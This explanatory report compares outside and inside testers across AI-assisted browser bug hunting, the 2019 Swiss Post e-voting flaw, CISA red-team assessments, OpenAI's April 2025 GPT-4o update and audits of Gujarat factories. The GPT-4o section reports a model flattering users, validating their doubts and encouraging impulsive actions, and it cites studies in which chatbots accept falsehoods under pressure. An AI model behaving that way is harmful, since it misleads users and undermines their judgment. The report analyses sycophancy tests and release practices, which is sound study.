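In 2026, AI models greatly increased the number of flaws that both groups could find. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the AI company Anthropic searched Firefox from outside with Claude Opus 4.6. In two weeks the model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, most of which did not become recognised vulnerabilities. Even so, Anthropic's search produced 22 of the 52 publicly catalogued Firefox flaws in the spike of February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox*.

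This was an impressive result for an outside team, but the team's main advantage seems to have been its tool. TechSpot's *Mozilla says Claude AI uncovered over 100 Firefox bugs* notes that many of the flaws were the kind that fuzzing typically finds, and Mozilla had been fuzzing for years.

Mozilla's next step came closer to testing that idea than anything else in the browser record. Its staff built their own system around the same model and later switched to a stronger one, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, but it fixed 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla, staff had found 271 of these with Mythos Preview for a single release, and outsiders had reported 41. Staff also found the remaining 111, about two-thirds of them with AI models and the rest by other methods such as fuzzing.

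Outsiders accounted for about 10% of the bugs fixed that month, compared with 30% of the Firefox reports in the 2012–2022 data. Their 41 bugs still exceeded the usual monthly total from all sources in 2025. Outsiders' output had grown, but their share fell because insiders' output had grown much faster. The comparison of shares is rough because the 10% counts fixes and the 30% counts reports, but it shows how quickly a change in tools can outweigh any lasting difference between the groups.

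The figures show that within weeks, Mozilla's staff could do much of what Anthropic's outside team had demonstrated. If Anthropic's success had depended on an outsider's point of view, Mozilla's staff should have had less success using AI without Anthropic's team. The figures don't show that insiders make better use of AI, because Mozilla's staff had a better model and search system in April than Anthropic's team had used earlier in the year.

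Both groups had missed some of the bugs for years. Mozilla's staff found one that was 20 years old and another that was 15. Another was in code that internal and external researchers had both fuzzed extensively. Many of the bugs were sandbox escapes, which let an attacker who already controls the restricted process that displays web pages reach the rest of the browser. Fuzzing is notoriously bad at finding these. Because insiders and outsiders both relied on it, they were likely to miss the same bugs.

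In recent years, however, outside security researchers working without AI had sent Mozilla several reports of sandbox escapes that exploited the same underlying weakness. Mozilla changed the browser's architecture to block the whole class instead of fixing each flaw separately. Staff later saw in the AI system's logs that it had repeatedly tried this route and failed. A count of outside reports would not reflect this wider benefit.

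Google had a similar surge. In *Stronger with every update* (2026), its Chrome security team says it fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive versions of the browser, more than in the previous 23 combined. Its AI system found one bug that had survived for more than 13 years. Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 bugs were reported by outsiders, so the total can't be used to compare outsiders with internal teams. The team also runs its models over the code several times, partly because results vary between runs. Some flaws that outsiders report may therefore be ones that Google's system would have found on its next run.

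### Bounties under pressure

AI also made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. The developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty programme in January 2026 because of such reports, according to SC Media. By March, Google had received more Chrome bug reports than in all of 2025.

Valid reports became a problem too, because they increasingly repeated what insiders already knew or were about to find. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) describes an increase in duplicates and cases where outsiders found a flaw before its internal tools did. Mozilla extended the period reserved for those tools to seven days and required a reproducible test case for every bounty. The duplicates are some of the best evidence that insiders and outsiders with similar tools find similar flaws. The new rules will make that overlap harder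 to see, because they discourage outsiders from reporting such flaws.

Google responded by cutting the basic reward for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500, and researchers pointed out that some rewards had fallen to a tenth of their former level, as SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports. It kept the top reward of $250,000 for a full-chain exploit, which combines several flaws into a complete attack. Google still expected to pay out more in total than the record $17.1 million it had paid across its programmes in 2025. The company was evidently willing to pay outsiders, but less for flaws that its own tools could find.

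In early October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its separate bounty programme for open-source software, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. About a week later, Google partly reversed the Chrome cuts, raising the basic reward for a memory-corruption flaw to $2,000 and offering up to $20,000 for high-impact flaws, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*. Differences between outside reports from before and after these dates will therefore reflect changes in rewards and rules for accepting reports, as well as what outsiders can find.

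Skilled outsiders could still find serious flaws in a browser that Google was searching every day with its own AI tools. In October, Google paid a record $250,000 to XBOW, an outside security company whose researchers had used an OpenAI model to build a full-chain Chrome exploit in six days, according to *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026). It is unknown whether Google's staff could have done the same with that model and six free days.

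## The Swiss Post electronic voting system, 2019

Browser bug trackers rarely show what testers were asked to look for, but the records are fuller for a Swiss internet voting system. Swiss Post, the national postal service, ran the system, and the Spanish company Scytl wrote it. Scytl vouched for its own work, specialists reviewed it under contract, and thousands of people signed up to attack it for rewards. In March 2019, three researchers who had joined none of these efforts read the source code and found a flaw that would have let altered votes pass verification.

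### Who examined the system

Swiss cantons have held trials of electronic voting since 2004. In 2016, four of them began using an earlier version of Swiss Post's system, which was approved for up to half of their voters. In 2018, Swiss Post proposed a new version, sVote 2.1, for up to 100% of voters.

For that, Swiss rules required complete verifiability, meaning that people checking an election's records can detect fraud even if most of the servers handling the votes are compromised. *Trust in E-Voting* (2018), a presentation by the Swiss Federal Chancellery, which helps authorise such systems, assumes only that one trustee in four behaves correctly and that the printing office keeps voters' codes secret. It also lists the steps the provider had to complete for approval: a proof that its cryptographic protocol met the requirements, an audit of that proof, certification by an accredited body,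 and publication of the source code.

Contracted specialists had begun this work on earlier documents. Two professors, Basin and Capkun, audited Swiss Post and Scytl's models and proofs between January and May 2017. In *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, Basin and Capkun (2017) reported five points that fell short of the Chancellery's requirements. After Swiss Post and Scytl substantially revised their documents, the professors judged that the proofs conformed. An archive at the University of Fribourg also lists two certificates that the accounting firm KPMG issued in June 2017, one for the functionality of electronic voting systems and one for their infrastructure and operation.

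It is unclear how much of the new version certifiers had examined. In a March 2019 press release, *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post called the published code certified. But Haines, Lewis and colleagues write in *How not to prove your election outcome* that certification of sVote 2.1 was still pending when they began their analysis.

Swiss Post released the code on 7 February 2019 and opened a public intrusion test on 25 February. For four weeks, anyone who accepted the rules could attack a copy of the system without risking prosecution. Swiss Post offered 100 to 50,000 Swiss francs per report, with the top reward for a way to manipulate votes undetected, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. The federal government and the cantons hired the security company SCRT to run the test and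 assess the reports.

According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), 3,186 people from 137 countries registered, 1,090 people or teams logged in, and 80 people sent in 173 reports. SCRT accepted 16 of these, all minor departures from best practice, and Swiss Post paid a total of 2,000 francs for them. No participant broke into the system, altered a vote or breached the secrecy of the ballot.

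*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) made the central flaw public on 12 March, while the intrusion test was still running. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern had each found it independently. Researchers soon found more flaws, and the Chancellery's final report lists three serious ones, all discovered outside the intrusion test.

| Group | What it examined | Terms and pay | What it found |
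|---|---|---|---|
| Scytl | Its own code and security proof | Supplier to Swiss Post | Possibly the central flaw in 2017, but this is disputed |
| Basin and Capkun | Models and proofs, January to May 2017 | Contract | Five breaches of the requirements, all resolved |
| Intrusion test participants | Running system, 25 February to 24 March 2019 | Rules of conduct; 100 to 50,000 francs per report | 16 minor flaws, for 2,000 francs in total |
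| Lewis, Pereira and Teague | Source code and documents, early 2019 | Not enrolled; findings outside the reward scheme | The central flaw and, with Haines, several others |

### A proof that nobody swapped the votes

Officials can protect the secrecy of paper votes by shaking the ballot box before they open it. In sVote, a series of servers shuffled the encrypted votes for the same reason. Each server changed the order of the list and re-encrypted every vote, so that nobody could match the new list to the old one. But a dishonest server could substitute different votes during this step, and the new list would look just as random.

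Each server therefore had to supply a proof of correct shuffling, which is mathematical evidence that the new list contains exactly the same votes as the old one. The proof doesn't reveal the order.

To build the proof, a server first commits to certain numbers, including the order it used. A commitment hides a number and prevents the server from changing it after learning which questions it has to answer. Otherwise, the server could choose numbers to fit the questions and "prove" something false.

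In simplified form, a commitment to the number a is

C = H^r × G^a

where H and G are public values and r is a random number that hides a. (The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a huge prime number.) The envelope stays sealed only if the server doesn't know how G and H are related. Suppose it knows that G = H^5. Then C = H^(r + 5a), and a commitment made with a = 1 and r = 18 can also pass as a commitment to a = 2 with r = 13, since both give H^23. Cryptographers call the secret number, here 5, a trapdoor. With numbers more than 600 digits long, nobody can feasibly work it out from G and H. The remaining danger is that someone learns it when the values are created.

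Scytl's code left this opening because each server generated its own public values by first picking secret numbers and then calculating the values from them. A dishonest server could keep the secrets instead of erasing them as an honest one would, and no auditor could detect this because the public values would look the same. Lewis and colleagues produced sample records in which the votes had changed and the proof still passed verification.

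The standard remedy is to calculate the values from a public starting point, with a function whose output nobody can control, and to have the auditors repeat the calculation. Scytl and Swiss Post adopted a published US standard for doing this.

The other serious flaws were in different proofs, including the proof that servers had decrypted the votes correctly. In such a proof, the computer derives the test question from a digest of the claim it is proving. Scytl's code left part of the claim out of the digest, so a cheater could choose that part after seeing the question. A related error affected the version that four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) maintains that this error would have produced invalid votes, which officials would have noticed at decryption, and rules out manipulation of past elections. Haines and colleagues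 agree that the invalid votes would have looked odd, but point out that the formal checks would still have passed.

### Why earlier checks did not stop it

Someone may have found the central flaw two years earlier. Swiss Post stated in its 12 March press release that the error had been "already identified in 2017" and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account two days later, and Lewis (2019) found that the two companies seemed to contradict each other. Haines and colleagues later learned that the system already contained code for generating the values properly but did not use it. As far as they knew, none of the official auditors had noticed this.

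If Swiss Post's account is right, the insiders or their contractors knew about the problem and nobody checked the repair. Any competent second team could have checked it, whoever employed them. If Scytl's account is right, the earlier reviewers never saw the flaw.

The written security proof was weak evidence that the code was secure. Scytl's proof assumed that the shuffling proof was reliable, based on an informal reading of the research paper behind it, and did not cover how the servers generated their values. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe the reasoning contained an error, so a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusions followed from the assumptions could have approved it in good faith. The decryption proof had a similar problem. Haines and colleagues found that the security report analysed an apparently correct version, while the specification and the code contained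 a different, flawed one.

Basin and Capkun finished before Scytl issued the 2018 proof that Lewis and colleagues criticised, so they may never have seen this exact assumption. In March 2018, however, Swiss Post (2018) announced that specialists from ETH Zurich had verified the mathematical proof for its protocol. Verifying a proof is valuable, but it can't reveal a difference between the proof and the code unless someone also reads the code.

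There was plenty of general expertise, but finding the flaw required someone who knew how shuffling proofs work and would trace one through code that Haines and colleagues call convoluted. People with that background seem to have found it quickly, since the three discoveries were independent and the first was published 33 days after Swiss Post released the code. The earlier reviewers therefore probably did not miss it through bad luck alone.

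Even specialists can leave the same unsafe method in their own software. Haines and colleagues found it in several other programming libraries, much as the programmers in the N-version experiments had failed on the same cases. One was a student's extension to a library from Haenni's research group in Bern. According to Haines and colleagues, the developers of these libraries understood the issue, and the danger was that other people would use the code without understanding it.

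The scope of the intrusion test made the flaw very hard for participants to demonstrate. The flaw allowed someone who already controlled a shuffling server to cheat, but participants attacked from outside and would first have had to break into that server. The rules also excluded attacks on voters' devices, the cantons' systems and the printers. Because the researchers had demonstrated the three serious flaws from the code and documents, without attacking the running system, the Chancellery ruled that their reports fell outside the test.

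People found more problems by reading the source code than through the intrusion test. By the end of the test, Swiss Post had accepted 28 of 84 reports about the source code (33%), three of them critical, and 16 of 173 reports from the intrusion test (9%), none of them critical. The two sets of reporters were examining different things, so the gap doesn't measure their relative ability.

The number of people who registered also overstates how much specialist attention the system received. If, for illustration, one person in 2,000 had the necessary skill, a random group of 3,186, the number who registered, would have about an 80% chance of including at least one such person. A random group of 80, the number who submitted reports, would have about a 4% chance. The example shows why a large crowd is a weak substitute for recruiting the few people who know the subject.

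The terms for seeing the code may have kept some of those people away. Swiss Post required a non-disclosure agreement that barred anyone from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication about it. If Lewis and colleagues had accepted those terms and sent their last message on 12 March, they could not have published before 26 April, a month after the intrusion test ended, and any further exchange would have restarted the 45 days. They instead used an unofficial copy and had researchers with official access confirm that it was genuine. They still agreed a timetable for publication with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

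Nobody knows how many specialists the agreement deterred. The agreement can't explain why the certifiers missed the flaw, because they worked under separate arrangements. Swiss law contributed to the discovery, because without the legal duty to publish the code, there would probably have been no unofficial copy to read.

### What the company and the government replied

Swiss Post acknowledged that the flaw could have allowed undetectable manipulation, but stressed that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. Scytl called the attacks "highly unlikely – not to say impossible – to perform", as iTnews' *E-voting vendor Scytl criticises researchers that found vulnerability* reports. Even if an attack was unlikely, the guarantee of complete verifiability still failed, because it was supposed to protect voters against dishonest insiders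 in particular.

In *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the Swiss Federal Chancellery concluded that the system did not meet the legal requirements, promised a review of the certification procedure, and told Swiss Post to reconsider its conditions for access to the code. The Chancellery then believed that the system already in use was unaffected. After researchers found the related error in that system, Swiss Post withdrew it from the vote of 19 May and later abandoned it.

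The discovery also helped voters in Australia, where the New South Wales electoral commission found the same defect in its iVote system, another Scytl product. Scytl supplied a patch before the state election that March, in which more than 230,000 people voted through iVote, according to Scytl's *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released*.

### Reforms and later results

In its final report on the intrusion test, the Chancellery acknowledged that the most valuable findings had concerned the source code and recommended considering rewards for such findings. It also wanted independent specialists more involved in development and quality checks. Swiss Post then developed a new system itself, published its code and set up a permanent bounty programme. By 2024, it was offering up to 50,000 francs for a critical vulnerability and up to 250,000 for undetected manipulation of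 the electronic ballot box, according to Swiss Post's *The key facts about the 2024 e-voting hacker test*.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery also began to hire the critics. Its *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* includes a commissioned report by Haenni and two colleagues, and in 2021 the Chancellery engaged Haines, Pereira and Teague to examine the new system. They reported further weaknesses in it while under contract. A contract alone doesn't stop an outsider from finding serious flaws, although who pays and on what terms can still matter.

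The 2021 examinations also show how much a verdict depends on what the examiner checks. Basin's *Review of Symbolic Proofs for Swiss Post's Voting System* (2021) reported that the models were well made and that software could check the proofs. Haines, Pereira and Teague, who examined the same protocol for the same client, found that its specification was still incomplete and that some of the weaknesses lay in what it left out. The two verdicts are compatible because Basin checked an abstract version of the protocol, while the other three examined its detailed design. An outsider who accepts the client's model as what needs checking can share the insiders' assumptions even without wanting to please them.

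Later intrusion tests have produced few serious findings. Swiss Post paid 500 francs after the 2022 test and 4,500 after the 2024 test. In July 2026, it received 85 reports, confirmed six, and paid about 38,000 francs for them, according to *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026). One finding was of high severity, but it could have affected only the availability of the voting server, not the security of votes. Participation had risen sharply since 2025, and 20 selected testers could examine the system in greater detail, so the higher payout has more than one possible cause. None of the findings was critical, but the 2019 test also produced no critical findings, even though the published code contained three critical flaws.

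Researchers are still questioning the system's assumptions. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) rank it among the most advanced voting protocols used in political elections, but argue that it needs machine-checked proofs and protection against a corrupt setup component, the part that prepares the election before anyone votes.

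## Warnings that insiders already had: a government penetration test and GPT-4o

Swiss Post and Scytl disagreed about whether anyone had spotted the central flaw in 2017. Two other cases have better evidence of an early internal warning. The security team of an American infrastructure operator told managers about a weakness that a government red team later used to get in. Staff at OpenAI said that a new version of ChatGPT's main model felt wrong, but the company released it anyway. In both cases, outsiders exposed a problem that insiders had already noticed.

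### A risk that managers had accepted

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team assessments for organisations that ask for them. Its November 2024 advisory, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes one at an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure (services a country depends on, such as power and water).

The assessment lasted about three months. The red team started with no knowledge of the organisation's technology and tried to enter the network, stay hidden and reach its most sensitive business systems. It then set off 13 events that defenders should notice, such as a simulated ransomware attack, to see how people and security tools reacted.

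Phishing emails to 13 employees failed because a security product that the team didn't know about blocked the malicious software. The product also raised an alert, which no defender read. The team then found a web server running outdated software with a known weakness. The server already had a hidden access tool on it, probably left by an outsider who had tested the organisation earlier. From there the team took control of the organisation's main Windows network and several sensitive systems, but it found no way to reach the industrial equipment.

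CISA thought the server so dangerous that it officially notified the organisation while the test was still running. The defenders started hunting for intruders only after that notice. They did fairly well on the Linux machines, and over several weeks they removed much of the red team's access, but they missed most of the team's activity on the Windows machines. In the 13 planned events, defenders blocked some suspicious traffic, but one alert that should have fired was switched off, and only two of nine users reported the simulated ransomware.

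After the test, the red team learned that the organisation's security team had already warned management about the server's outdated software, and that management had accepted the risk. The security team then set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws, and a participant used the weakness to break in. The break-in helped the security team win management's support for a protective filter in front of the server. But staff set the filter to monitor traffic without blocking it, and the organisation had no working process for checking whether the repair worked.

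CISA concluded that leaders had given low priority to a weakness their own security team had identified, and had misjudged the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do. CISA doesn't report the leaders' reasons, so we don't know what other risks they were dealing with at the time.

The red team told the defenders about a leftover access tool they hadn't known was there, although they had known about the weakness that probably allowed someone to install it. The history also suggests that an outside finding can persuade managers to act when an inside warning has not. However, the outsider had broken in, while the security team had apparently only warned that somebody could. A break-in by the organization's own staff might have been just as persuasive if managers had allowed it.

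### A well-defended organisation that saw almost nothing

An earlier CISA assessment, in 2022, exposed a different problem. CISA (2023) describes a large organisation with mature defences that regularly commissioned or ran penetration tests and fixed what they found. The red team found no easy way in through more than three million internet addresses and could not crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it obtained.

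The team got in by phishing instead and spread across several sites. An extra login check kept it out of one sensitive system, and it ran out of time before reaching another. Nobody appears to have noticed any of this. The team then took 13 actions meant to provoke a response, and the organisation reported no reaction to 10 of them. In the other three cases, staff isolated and examined one computer, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported the simulated ransomware.

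CISA mentions no earlier warning that managers had ignored. As far as the record shows, the defenders were watching the network but didn't see the intruders. An outside test is useful here because defenders can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed. But an internal red team that kept its plans from the defenders could have revealed the same weakness.

The organisation in the 2024 advisory already knew about its vulnerable server. Its managers needed to act on the warning and check the repair. Another report of the same weakness would have helped only if they had responded to it differently.

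### What OpenAI knew before the release

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from the following week, blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback and did not mention any doubts among staff. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), disclosed those doubts on 2 May. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compares the second explanation to a good postmortem of a service outage, after criticising the first as "relatively thin".

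OpenAI trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

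| Evidence before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
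| Sycophancy test | Flattery and excessive agreement | No such test in the release process |

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

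Accounts differ on how specific the staff's warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created an internal chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded that discussion in the formal test results. The difference matters because managers are easier to excuse if they overruled a vague unease rather than a specific warning about sycophancy.

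OpenAI's managers therefore had to weigh the testers' unease against good quantitative results. They went with the results, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". The case is a mixture under the opening section's classification because staff noticed something and managers overruled them, but nobody had built the test that could have settled the question.

### How users exposed it

Users in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But after the full release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

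The trial users and the people who complained in public were all outsiders, so being outside the company can't explain why only the second group exposed the problem. The trial recorded ratings, preferences and usage, none of which shows whether a user enjoyed an answer because it was flattering. People who complained in public could describe what was wrong and show others an absurd example. But they were self-selected, so we can't tell from their complaints alone how most users felt.

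By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the update was unacceptable. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

The company had also received a warning from outsiders before the release. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders got many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but the company still released the update in April. It evidently gave these private messages less weight than it gave public ridicule a month later.

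Public pressure didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and Altman acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even minor updates along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. The volunteers would give outsiders a larger role, but the commitment to block releases would address the April decision more directly because it would make internal warnings harder to overrule.

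### Testing for sycophancy in 2026

OpenAI has since made reducing sycophancy a standard goal. Its system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, listed lower sycophancy among the model's main advances. OpenAI and Anthropic also checked for sycophancy when they tested each other's models that summer, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). By September 2026, OpenAI required new models of GPT-6 Astra's class to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use them internally, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also tested whether Astra encouraged emotional reliance in users under 18.

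Outside researchers can now choose from several sycophancy tests that measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how far it protects the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas.

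ELEPHANT tests whether a model validates the user's feelings and views, avoids giving clear guidance, or accepts the user's description of a situation without question, according to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026). Another test, SYCON Bench, measures how quickly a model changes its position under repeated pressure, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) studies excessive praise and cites an expert survey whose title calls AI sycophancy a "fragmented construct".

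This variety matters for a company that wants to avoid another release like the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A model may keep answering that Canberra is the capital of Australia when a user disagrees, and still call a reckless plan brilliant. If OpenAI had tested the update only for changed answers to factual questions, it might have passed.

The problem also persisted after the first round of fixes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes research in which AI systems validated people's actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. In November 2026, the University of Cincinnati publicised a study in which repeated pushing could get chatbots to accept obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), the university added that AI companies had made substantial changes since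 the study.

### How much a warning should count

A warning that proved right may have been one of dozens at the time, most of them mistaken, so ignoring it was a less obvious error than it looks in hindsight. We also hear mainly about the warnings that came true, because companies seldom write publicly about those they were right to overrule. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out well.

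Security staff face this problem. In an advisory on a test at a federal agency, CISA (2024) describes an "unmanageable amount of noise" and says that bureaucracy and decentralised teams hindered the defenders. In August 2026, CISA published the results of simultaneous red-team assessments at two organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one was receiving thousands of false alerts, many rated more severe than the genuine ones. Its staff examined some genuine alerts but couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did, and dismissed the alerts as false.

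A made-up example shows how false alarms weaken a warning. Suppose that one model update in 20 is badly sycophantic, and that testers say something feels off about 80% of the sycophantic updates and 30% of the others. After a warning, the chance that an update is sycophantic is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12%.

About seven out of eight warnings would be false alarms, so a manager who overruled them would usually be right, but overruling them could still be a bad policy. If releasing a sycophantic update does ten times as much harm as a delay, a delay is worthwhile whenever the chance that the update is sycophantic exceeds 10%. The warning raises that chance from 5% to 12%, which is enough to justify a delay.

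A good result in a user trial should reassure managers only if sycophantic updates tend to do worse in such trials. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it is more plausible that they do better. If 90% of sycophantic updates and 60% of the others do well in trials, a good result after a warning raises the chance of sycophancy from 12% to about 17%. OpenAI weighed the trial results against its testers' doubts, but those results could hardly have shown that the testers were wrong about flattery.

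Sycophancy in GPT-4o was a foreseeable risk. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI had itself recently identified sycophancy as a behaviour to avoid. The infrastructure operator's original decision to accept its security risk is harder to judge, because we don't know what else its managers had to fix. But after an outsider had broken in through the weakness, it was clear even at the time that someone should check whether the new filter blocked attacks.

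A second team can make a warning more convincing. In the example, if another team with the same error rates independently raises the same concern, the chance of sycophancy rises from 12% to 27%, whether that team works inside or outside the company. Reducing false alarms can help even more. If the original testers wrongly objected to 5% of sound updates instead of 30%, their warning alone would raise the chance to 46%.

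The other organisation in CISA's 2026 assessments, a water utility, suggests that such improvements are possible. The red team used similar methods there, but defenders isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) attributes this to the utility's knowledge of its normal activity and its defenders' authority to act quickly, rather than to a bigger budget. The red team still gained full control of the utility's network, and two organisations are too few to prove the explanation.

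At both the infrastructure operator and OpenAI, the immediate failure was in how managers responded to a warning. Another tester would have prevented it only if managers had given that tester's findings more weight than their own staff's. Outsiders may have that extra weight if they can demonstrate the harm, publish their findings or call on a regulator. Without some such power, an outsider who reports privately to the same managers is in much the same position as the security team whose warning they set aside. An organisation can also give more weight to its own staff's warnings, for example by requiring a senior manager to answer each serious one in writing and having someone else verify the repair.

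## Factory auditors in Gujarat and the terms for AI evaluators

Outsiders who report to a regulator have power that an ignored security team lacks, but this helps only if they report honestly. In Gujarat, India, outside auditors measured factories' pollution for a regulator that could have a factory's electricity cut off. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that changed these terms. The experiment matters for AI because developers also choose the outsiders who evaluate their models, and usually offer to pay them.

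### How factories bought their audits

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. These auditors were second parties by the opening section's definitions, although Duflo and colleagues use the more common term "third-party auditors".

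The system had safeguards against the conflict of interest. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the Board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for filing false reports. But prices suggested many audits were incomplete. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost around 40,000. An auditor who skipped some samples could charge less, and one with a reputation for leniency could expect more work.

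### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to this type of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them, chosen at random, entered the reformed system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually about 10 days after the audit. Auditors knew someone might check their readings, but not which ones.

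In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant p, they calculated

d(p) = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings

They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of 0 meant the auditor and the college agreed on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

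Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories still audited under the old system. The auditors there did not know about these checks, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulates, the small particles in smoke. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. The colleges found only 19% in that range. They found 59% above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports.

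| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates at 75–100% of the limit, according to colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| All pollutants, readings within the limit, according to colleges | about 56% | about 62% |
| Excess of reported over measured compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

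The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still reported too many readings just below the limit.

Day-to-day variation in pollution would sometimes make an honest auditor and an honest college disagree, but it would not cluster the auditors' readings just below the limit. Factories in both groups knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on those days. That might explain part of the gap under the old system, but it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the reform.

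Differences in skill can't explain the result either. Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a factory in the reformed system than at one in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues compared auditors' readings directly with the colleges', the difference within firms was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because they had far fewer paired readings.

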